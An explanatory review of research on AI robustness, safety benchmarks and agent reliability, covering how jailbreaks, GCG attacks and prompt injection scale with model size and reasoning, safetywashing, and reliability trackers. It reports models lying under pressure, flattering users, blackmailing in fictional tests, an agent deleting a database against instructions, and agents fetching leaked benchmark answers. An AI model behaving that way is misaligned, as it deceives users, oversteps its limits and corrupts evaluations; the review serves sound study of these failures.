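Howe and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run because the lines for larger models lie higher. Suppose that after 100 units of compute go into adversarially training a small model, an attacker needs 1 unit per input. With a slope of 0.5, 400 units of training would raise the attacker's requirement to 2. If the defender instead uses the 400 units on a larger model with a *k* three times as high, the attacker needs 6. The defender's compute has then grown fourfold and the attacker's sixfold. If every increase in size raised the line enough, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending.

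This extrapolates well beyond the models tested. The estimate of the defender's compute also omits the compute needed to build the larger model, though developers usually build one for other reasons. A more serious problem is that attacks on larger models take more compute partly because those models take more compute to run. An attacker who can develop an attack on a small model and reuse it on a large one avoids much of that extra compute.

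### Cheap attacks and later training

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak attacks on chat models. They measured how much compute an attack needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests, and how many requests it had succeeded on after ten tries. The table gives results for GCG and for a set of ready-made jailbreak templates, with compute in trillions of operations.

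| Qwen2.5 chat model | GCG: compute for 50% | GCG: success in ten tries | Templates: compute for 50% | Templates: success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

The compute needed for GCG rose twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, probably mostly because the largest has about 15 times as many parameters and so takes more compute to run. The compute needed for the templates rose less than threefold, and they still worked on nearly every request, so a sensible attacker would use them instead. GCG strings developed on the 0.5-billion-parameter model also worked on 15% of requests when reused against Qwen3-8B, a newer and much larger model.

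In the same experiments, later training made one model easier to attack while its size stayed fixed, as expected under the trade-off claim. Tulu 3 is an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a version from each stage of its training. The templates succeeded within ten tries on 50% of requests after the first stage of instruction training, 67% after a second stage based on preferences between answers, and 90% after a third stage that rewards answers a program can check. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the later stages contained too few attacks and rewarded things other than careful refusal.

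Safety training can also help against one attack and hurt against another. An attacker that rewrites its requests succeeded 98% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 75% of the time against a version with extra safety training, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. The extra training used attacks written in ordinary language, which GCG's strings don't resemble.

Differences between developers' models are even harder to explain by size. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 18.4% on one with 8 billion, and 62.0% on a Mistral model with 7 billion.

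### More reasoning before the answer

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering, while keeping each model's size and training fixed. The models had no training on the attacks.

In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked section of text that the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer. The success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, both for a static attack and for an adaptive one in which another language model learned from its failed attempts. The same happened in most settings when the model answered questions using a web page that contained injected instructions. More reasoning also helped against a set of 35 known jailbreaks.

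Longer reasoning did not help when the adaptive attacker sought information on harmful topics. The attacker succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues blame the scoring more than the model, because the attacker often removed the harmful purpose from a request, and the model then gave general information that its policy allowed but the automatic grader counted as harmful. If they are right, we can learn little from the result about requests that are clearly harmful. It does show that longer reasoning can't settle what the rules leave unclear. They compare the model to a judge, who may apply the law better with more time but can't fix a badly written law.

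Forty human testers also tried to break o1-preview without knowing which level of reasoning they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the team tried the successful prompts on other levels, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest. More reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts testers needed, a much smaller gain in robustness than in the mathematical tests.

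Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its success rate at keeping a secret key from users rose from about 60% to 80%. But more reasoning made little difference to how often the models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% however long it reasoned.

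These figures count only the final answer, and some models show users their reasoning as well. When Wu and colleagues looked for the injected content or the secret in the reasoning itself, longer reasoning made matters worse. For one 14-billion-parameter model, robustness to injection by this measure fell from about 90% to below 20%. Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance to slip. If each token has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token among *L* is

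$$1-(1-p)^{L}$$

If *p* is 0.01%, the probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much this matters depends on the attack. A secret key that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, but a shop's agent does no harm if it mentions the instruction on a doctored receipt and then ignores it. The risk grows if the agent can use tools while it is still reasoning, because it may follow the instruction and issue a refund before it reaches a final answer.

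*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) later found that more reasoning did help with an unusual kind of harmful request, in which the harmful aim was scattered through a long text and the model had to piece it together. OpenAI's open gpt-oss responded safely 27.0% of the time with low reasoning effort, 64.6% with medium and 80.4% with high, though going from medium to high more than doubled the length of its reasoning. More reasoning seems to help more when a model would otherwise overlook something than when it has already understood the request and must decide whether to comply.

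### Reasoning about altered images

Reasoning helped little with images altered by an attacker. A version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of a set of altered images, and still misclassified 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that reasoning can help a model resist an attack only if the model can still interpret the attacked input, and that it can interpret that input only if its training included something similar.

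McDonald and colleagues tested three models of similar design, one with no adversarial training, one with a little, and one with a lot. The attacker altered a picture to make the model name the wrong shape, colour or texture. The researchers used extra compute by repeating an instruction that contradicted the attack. Five repetitions raised the number of steps the attacker needed from 25 to 63 for the model with the most adversarial training, but only from 6 to 7 for the model with none.

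A second test, on 200 altered photographs, gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points for the model without adversarial training and by 9.5 and 11 points for the other two. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but with 200 photographs the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 points could be due to chance. A model with 90 billion parameters gained only half a point, so size didn't substitute for adversarial training. On this evidence, reasoning adds to earlier work on robustness but can't replace it.

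### A theorem about learning from examples

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, prove that, for a simplified model, greater capacity makes this learning more robust. Their bound is

$$\text{worst-case error} \le \text{ordinary error} + C_1\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + \text{small terms}$$

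where *ρ* is how far an adversary may shift the tasks, *d* is the number of input variables, *m* measures the model's capacity and *N* is now the number of examples. The shift that the model can safely tolerate grows with the square root of *m*, so tolerating twice the shift takes about four times the capacity.

The theorem covers a single-layer network with simplified attention, fitting a linear relationship to data with Gaussian noise. It also assumes that the model has learned to do this well. To see whether the pattern holds more widely, Zhang and colleagues gave 21 real models examples with some labels reversed, and measured how many wrong labels each could tolerate before its accuracy fell below 70%. Models that couldn't do the task from correct examples had almost no robustness, whatever their size. This is partly because a model that starts below 70% must score zero. Among the models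 that could do the task, robustness tended to rise with capacity, but a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters did slightly worse than one with 3 billion.

### From small models to frontier systems

Howe and colleagues' results apply most directly to the classifiers that filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They are weaker evidence about a whole commercial system, which is larger, writes free text and usually combines several safeguards. An attacker also needs a model's weights to run GCG on it, and most leading companies keep those secret. But none of the attacks in these scaling experiments was designed around a particular defence, so real attackers may do better.

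Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, offer some evidence that trends in small models also hold in more capable ones. They removed the safety training from 22 open models and used them to jailbreak 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in more than 600 pairings. More capable targets were harder to jailbreak, and more capable attackers succeeded more often. Success depended on the gap between attacker and target on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets closely predicted the results for closed reasoning models. The most capable of these was OpenAI's o3, from 2025, so the curve may not hold for the models of late 2026.

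This trend doesn't separate the effect of capability from that of developers' safety efforts. Four early Llama models, for example, resisted attack far better than their scores predicted, probably because their developer had trained them heavily for safety. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

Panfilov and colleagues' middle estimate across targets can be written as

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 0.45\left(\frac{a/(1-a)}{t/(1-t)}\right)^{1.73}$$

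where *ρ* is again the attack success rate, and *a* and *t* are now the attacker's and target's scores. If both score 60%, the attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests. If the target improves to 80% and the attacker does not, success falls to about 8%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore expect human testers to become less effective as models overtake them. But if the attacker also improves to 80%, perhaps by switching to a newer open model, success returns to 31%.

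## What safety benchmarks measure: a study of their correlation with capability

Panfilov and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models were harder to jailbreak. A year earlier, in *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues had found a weak tendency for more capable models to be easier to jailbreak. Their study went beyond jailbreaks to test whether a model's score on each of the best-known safety benchmarks mainly reflects how capable it is. If it does, a company can raise its score by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*, presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

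### From test scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models twelve ordinary benchmarks, covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and similar subjects. They arranged the scores in a matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They then standardised each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate. A technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum, the *first principal component*, is the model's capability score:

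$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_{j} w_j\, z_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model *i*'s standardised score on benchmark *j*, and $w_j$ is that benchmark's weight. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, so this single number captured 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores.

The next step was to rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer. The *capabilities correlation* is Spearman's rank correlation between the two. When no models tie, it is

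$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks and *n* is the number of models.

Suppose there are five models, two capability tests and two safety tests:

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Ethics quiz | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 55% | −1.5 | 52% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 50% | −1.0 | 61% | 45% |
| C | 40% | 60% | −0.5 | 58% | 70% |
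| D | 60% | 65% | 1.0 | 70% | 40% |
| E | 70% | 70% | 2.0 | 83% | 55% |

With only two capability tests, both get the same weight, $1/\sqrt{2}$. Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above average on each, which gives it a capability score of 2.0. The models rank in the same order on the ethics quiz as on capability, except that B and C are swapped. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For resistance to attack, they add up to 26, and the correlation is −30%. If the developer of model E announced its ethics score as a safety achievement, one could fairly reply that a model this capable would probably have scored well anyway, but that reply wouldn't work for a good score on resistance to attack.

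With twelve benchmarks, the weights differ. A reader asked online why the team hadn't used a plain average. A team member replied that their method gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models well, but that an average would probably give similar results.

For scale, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. They treat correlations below 40% as low.

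### Which benchmarks follow capability

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The table gives a selection. For the two image benchmarks, ordinary accuracy on ImageNet replaces the capability score.

| Benchmark | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognising unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers find them hard | 98% |
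| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| ANLI | Reasoning about sentences that people wrote to fool older models | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer, as judged by a language model | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests inside jailbreaks that people wrote | −31% |
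| Gradient attacks on ImageNet | Classifying pictures altered by projected gradient descent | −42% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| Hazardous biology | Getting questions about dangerous biology wrong | −88% |

ImageNet-A and ANLI were both built from examples that models of the time got wrong, and newer models largely lack those weaknesses. AdvGLUE, a language test with typos and misleading rewordings added, has a 66% correlation with capability, compared with 62% for the original questions, so the changes made little difference to what the benchmark measured. Ren and colleagues suspect that static tests are especially likely to correlate with capability. However, the jailbreak tests were not adaptive either, since they used fixed templates or attacks carried over from other models.

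The −42% figure for gradient attacks comes from roughly 60 classifiers, more than 50 of which were versions of just four networks, hardened to different degrees by adversarial training. Much of that figure may therefore reflect the ordinary accuracy that each network lost through hardening, rather than a trend across generations of classifiers.

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, not whether it will do it. MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records how ruthlessly a model behaves, had a −50% correlation with capability. Small changes to a test can affect the correlation just as much. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates at −37% when the questions are ambiguous but at 77% when the text supplies the answer, because those questions mostly test reading comprehension. BBQ includes the second version for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found Google DeepMind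 reporting it as a safety result.

The −88% correlation for hazardous biology is nearly inevitable, since the score is the share of questions about dangerous knowledge that a model gets wrong. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that one may judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help to design a weapon. The score doesn't measure whether a model will share what it knows. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that models' knowledge relevant to chemical weapons rose slightly over a year, while refusals of harmful chemistry requests barely improved.

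### How a calibration score can hide accuracy

Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If $p_c$ is the share of correct answers among those given with confidence *c*, the score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

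A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement term of 0.6 × 0.4, so its Brier score is 0.24. A more capable but overconfident model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of 0.01 and a refinement term of 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.10. The overconfident model gets the better (lower) score despite its worse calibration because it is right more often.

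On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, chat models' Brier scores correlated with their accuracy at 95.5%. Ren and colleagues recommend using only the square root of the Brier score's calibration term, the *RMS calibration error*, which correlated with accuracy at 20%. That correlation was higher on other tests, at 39% for medical questions and 48% for questions about physical common sense.

Discarding the refinement term also has a drawback. The modest model is perfectly calibrated, but it is equally confident in every answer, so a shop can't use its confidence to decide which enquiries to pass to a human. If it gave 100% confidence to the answers it got right and 0% to the rest, its accuracy would be the same and its refinement term would fall to zero. A model can therefore lower this term by better separating its right answers from its wrong ones, as well as by giving fewer wrong answers.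 A buyer would want to see accuracy, calibration error and the Brier score.

### Working on what scale won't solve

Ren and colleagues want safety research to aim for *differential safety progress*, an improvement in a safety property beyond what general gains in capability would bring. Effective robustness applies a similar idea to image classifiers. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report the capabilities correlation of new safety benchmarks and design benchmarks with low correlations, and that developers claim a safety advance only when they have made differential progress. Following this advice requires comparable measurements from year to year, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the standardised data to track fairness, privacy and explainability don't exist.

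The reason for this advice is that researchers who spend years on a problem will have gained little if larger models would have solved it anyway, so they should work on problems that would otherwise persist. Ren and colleagues add that a good safety technique can make a property start to improve with scale. For example, if adversarial training became so effective that every larger model was also harder to attack, the capabilities correlation of the attack benchmarks would rise. This would make the benchmarks easier to use for safetywashing, even though the correlation had risen because the research succeeded.

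A problem can be important even if its benchmark correlates highly with capability. A patient who gets false medical advice from a chatbot today isn't helped if next year's model is more accurate. A property can also lag behind capability even when both rank models in the same order. Ren and colleagues stress that more capable models don't necessarily bring less overall risk, because better factual knowledge comes with better knowledge of weapons. Their argument is about where additional research will do the most good, and it is persuasive on that question, provided that the correlations hold up.

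### Can correlations from 2024 predict later models?

One reader objected online that more capable models have often had more safety work too, and that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing suitable models. A member of the team agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the choice of models and capability tests, but described them as a practical first step towards finding the problems that scale won't solve. The team member thought the method worked best on models built with the same techniques, ideally from one family.

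The study's own appendix shows how much the techniques matter. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which haven't had the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They say that the results generally changed little, but for harmful requests they changed a good deal:

| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with no attack | −66% | −18% |
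| Human jailbreaks | −79% | −31% |
| Jailbreaks refined by another language model | −79% | −43% |
| GCG | −62% | −28% |

Base models have little training in refusal, so more capable ones are probably just better at producing harmful answers. A very weak model may score as safe because its reply is useless, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did when it couldn't read Wei and colleagues' disguised requests. Chat training seems to have weakened the link between capability and harm, and more safety training could still reverse it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a roughly 40-fold increase between model generations in the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak.

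The sample was also narrow. Every chat model in the main analysis was open, eight of the 26 came from the Qwen1.5 family, and 14 had no more than 14 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues left out closed models, partly because they couldn't get the internal probabilities that some tests require. When they scored GPT-4o separately on most of the capability tests, it was well ahead of all the others. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about the heavily safety-trained commercial models that most people use.

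### Newer models, weaker patterns

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a similar analysis on newer models. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and correlated it with two kinds of safe behaviour. They started with models from 2024 and 2025 and later added more, including some from 2026.

| Safe behaviour | First set | Expanded set |
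|---|---|---|
| Not complying with harmful requests under jailbreak | +8% (21 models) | +34% (41 models) |
| Not blackmailing or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios | −44% (21 models) | −16% (40 models) |

Both correlations moved in the hopeful direction, and the one for jailbreaks now has the same sign as in Panfilov and colleagues' experiments. But neither change is statistically clear, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. Their results also show how unreliable small samples are. With seven models, they saw a strong trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and correctly recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −64%, but with 18 models the correlation was +2%. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

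The Brier problem also appears in another form in R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. On its main metric, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models tested. The models' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a 71% correlation with MMLU, while the share of safe records they labelled correctly had a correlation of only 16%. A developer could therefore describe the benchmark as closely tied to capability or nearly independent of it, depending on which metric it reported.

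Knowing who built a model may be more useful for predicting its safety than knowing how capable it is. Among the more capable models, Wang and colleagues found jailbreak safety scores ranging from 0.45 to 0.99 on a scale of 0 to 1, and scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks ranging from 0.01 to 1.00. Much of the variation that capability didn't explain was associated with the developer. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) likewise attributes differences between models largely to alignment work and specialised training. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first in capability but ninth for safety on an index of risky behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a close second in capability, was the safest. The gap between the two rankings is not surprising, because the index includes tests of jailbreaking, overconfidence and dishonesty, areas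 in which the 2024 study found low or negative correlations with capability.

Which model ranks as safer depends on the test. *DeepSight* (2026) compared 14 models on several severe risks, and none came first on more than two of them. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the best overall score but the worst score for manipulation.

Results from 2026 are still mixed. *LPS-Bench* (2026) finds that more capable models generally act more safely on long computer-use tasks, especially proprietary models, which may also have had more safety training. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, finds almost no such benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol was the most capable of the 15 models by 0.54 points, but it was barely better at avoiding harm than Kimi-K2.6,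 which scored 1.06 points lower on capability.

### Honesty and sycophancy

A model can do well on TruthfulQA, which is often taken as a test of honesty, simply by knowing more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, separated honesty from knowledge. The researchers asked each model about a fact several times in a neutral way to establish what it believed. Then they gave it a task that rewarded a false answer, such as drafting a press statement for someone with something to hide. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's own belief, whether or not that belief was correct.

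Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87% with accuracy and −60% with honesty. Lying was common. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because a model with no consistent belief about a fact can't lie about it, and weak models probably have fewer consistent beliefs. Still, these results don't suggest that scale makes models more honest. Overseers also can't rely on models' visible reasoning as much as before, since AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

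The −67% correlation for sycophancy could have a similar explanation. To flatter a user, a model must first work out what the user wants to hear, and some of the smallest models in the 2024 sample may have been unable to. The team thought it reasonable to expect the trend to reverse as models improve. This had already happened on TruthfulQA, where larger models at first did worse because they had learned more popular misconceptions, and still larger ones then did better. Sycophancy does not yet seem to have gone away. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026), an anonymous summary of *ForesightSafety Bench*, describes it as nearly universal among the leading models tested. That is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether the more capable of those models flatter users more or less than the others.

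### Two ways to count hallucinations

A model *hallucinates* when it makes something up and presents it as fact. In the 2024 study, more capable models generally did better on hallucination tests. For chat models, the correlation between capability and scores on one such test, HaluEval, was 57%. Whether this trend has continued depends on how hallucination is measured.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult factual questions to 36 models and told them to answer only if confident. They define the hallucination rate as

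$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer fully correctly, so higher accuracy doesn't automatically lower it. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, and its rate was 26%. Jackson and colleagues concluded that a model's overall intelligence doesn't reliably predict how much it hallucinates.

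By late 2026 the leading models knew far more. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it must answer about 12% incorrectly. GPT-5's 2025 figures imply that it answered about 49% incorrectly. The two question sets differ, but the new one is harder for most models because it leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is real.

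The hallucination rate has improved much less among the most accurate models. Fable 5.2 doesn't get 21% of questions fully right, and it answers about 57% of those wrongly. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates, at 4%, which shows that a highly capable model can learn to abstain when it doesn't have the answer. The next lowest is 8%, from LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. As with the Brier score, the total number of errors falls as models learn more, while how often they guess depends more on how developers train them. The total matters most for everyday questions, but the hallucination rate is more useful to someone working at the edge of a model's knowledge.

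Models still struggle to recognise that a question has no answer, even when they have all the evidence. *HalluWorld* (2026) gave models long records of computer sessions and asked about their contents. Reasoning models hallucinated in 5.9% to 21.0% of cases and standard models in 26.3% to 56.5%. But when the right response was "cannot determine", even strong models such as GPT-5.5 and o3 were wrong about a quarter of the time. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 did best on these questions at its high reasoning setting, with 84.3% correct, but its low, medium and very high settings all did worse than no reasoning.

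## AI agents with no attacker present: accuracy and reliability

An agent can do damage without anyone attacking it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a working database despite instructions not to, and an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong advice about a refund. A tribunal made the airline pay for the chatbot's mistake. To find out whether more capable agents are also more reliable, the team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but the team found only small improvements in reliability.

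### Tasks, repeats and disturbances

The study used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. People typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and talks to a simulated customer who wants to change or cancel a booking. It succeeds only if it leaves the airline's database in exactly the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

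Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where the developer allowed it, the team set the model to always choose its most probable next word, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors on busy servers.

The team then varied the test conditions. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In another, tools had a 20% chance of failing. In a third, the tools returned the same data under different field names or in a different format. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked whether the agent had broken any rules, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity.

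### Four dimensions, one score

*Consistency* is the average of three scores. One is for outcomes, and uses the average of $(2p-1)^2$ described earlier, where *p* is the success rate on a task. One compares the actions an agent took on each attempt, both which kinds it used and in what order. The last is for resources such as time and money:

$$\text{resource consistency} = \exp\left(-\text{average of } \frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)$$

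Here *μ* is the mean amount of a resource that the agent uses on a task, and *σ* is the standard deviation across attempts. An agent that uses the same amount on every attempt at a task scores 1.

*Robustness* is the average of three ratios of disturbed to ordinary accuracy, for failing tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions.

*Predictability* is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The team also reports calibration and *discrimination* separately. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. An agent whose confidence carries no information scores 0.5.

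*Safety* has a narrow meaning here. It covers the damage an agent does by mishandling a legitimate task:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide catastrophic actions by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

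### What improved

Calibration and compliance with rules improved noticeably. Across all 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, calibration ranges from 0.36 to 0.93 and compliance from 0.67 to 0.99, and the most recent models break far fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench is still an incorrect charge or refund.

Consistency barely changed. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they can solve a task in more ways.

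Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 80.0% of tasks. Its confidence is a reasonable guide to its overall success rate (calibration 0.80) but almost useless for choosing which tasks to give to a human (discrimination 0.54).

Most agents coped almost perfectly with failing tools, but many did worse when the instructions were merely reworded. Robustness scores for rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy.

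### Mistakes in the measurements

The first version of the study scored outcome consistency incorrectly. Its formula slightly overestimated the variation between attempts, which gave a negative result for any task with mixed outcomes, and the software replaced negative results with zero. As a result, four successes in five attempts scored no higher than three in five. Four outside readers noticed the mistake. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four in five and 0.04 for three in five. It still gives slightly high scores, because five attempts can produce lopsided results by chance. A task with a true success rate of 50% will score 0.2 on average over five attempts.

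The team also closed three ways agents could get GAIA's answers. The correct answer was in a file in a directory that the agent could open. The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell it was taking a well-known test. Many agents went to websites that host copies of the answers. While fixing these leaks, the team found that its software had caused every task with a certain type of spreadsheet to fail. Closing the leaks would lower accuracy and fixing the spreadsheet failures would raise it, so figures from the first version aren't comparable with the final ones.

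Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also make an agent look unreliable. An agent that solves a task and is confident in its answer will appear overconfident if the key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set of τ-bench airline tasks with results on the 26 without faults. Predictability and safety were better on the smaller set for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

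The main finding held after these corrections. Princeton reports that the models added for the final version were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. The study still covers only two benchmarks and uses only one way of turning models into agents for each. It also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How large the lag is

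The tracker's most reliable agent is 74.6% accurate and scores 0.87 for reliability. One of its weakest agents is 27.6% accurate and scores 0.76 for reliability. Accuracy climbed steadily during the study, so the first can represent a recent agent and the second an early one.

| Measure | Weaker agent | Top agent | Change in distance from a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 27.6% | 74.6% | −65% |
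| Overall reliability | 0.76 | 0.87 | −46% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.69 | 0.83 | −45% |
| Calibration | 0.56 | 0.93 | −84% |
| Discrimination | 0.59 | 0.75 | −39% |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.91 | 0.84 | +78% |
| Compliance with rules | 0.84 | 0.98 | −88% |

Accuracy rose by 47 points and reliability by 11, so accuracy gained more than four times as much. The gap is smaller in the last column, where errors fell by 65% and the shortfall in reliability by 46%, a ratio of about 1.4. Reliability started at 0.76, so it could gain at most 24 points. It lags on both measures, but looks nearly stationary only when measured in points.

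The overall score also hides large differences. Calibration and compliance improved proportionally more than accuracy did. Robustness to rewording got worse, although the top agent still completes many more reworded tasks than the weaker one. (The tracker rounds its scores to two decimals, so the changes in the smallest shortfalls are approximate.)

The overall reliability score also partly reflects accuracy. The 15 agents' rankings by accuracy and by reliability have a correlation of about 88%. One third of the reliability score is predictability, measured by the Brier score, which improves when an agent is right more often, as Ren and colleagues had found for chat models. Without predictability, the correlation falls to about 65%. Predictability also accounts for nearly four-fifths of the top agent's advantage in reliability. When only consistency and robustness are averaged, the top agent's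 shortfall is only 23% smaller than the weaker agent's. These two dimensions therefore lag further behind accuracy than the overall score does.

### Why very weak agents look consistent

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency depends on it. For a task with success rate *p*, outcome consistency is $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 when the agent always fails or always succeeds and 0 when it succeeds half the time.

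The same is true of the average over many tasks. If an agent's overall accuracy is *a*, then

$$\text{outcome consistency} \ge (2a-1)^2$$

because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. An agent with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1, but one with 99% accuracy can't score below 0.96. Nor can one with 1%.

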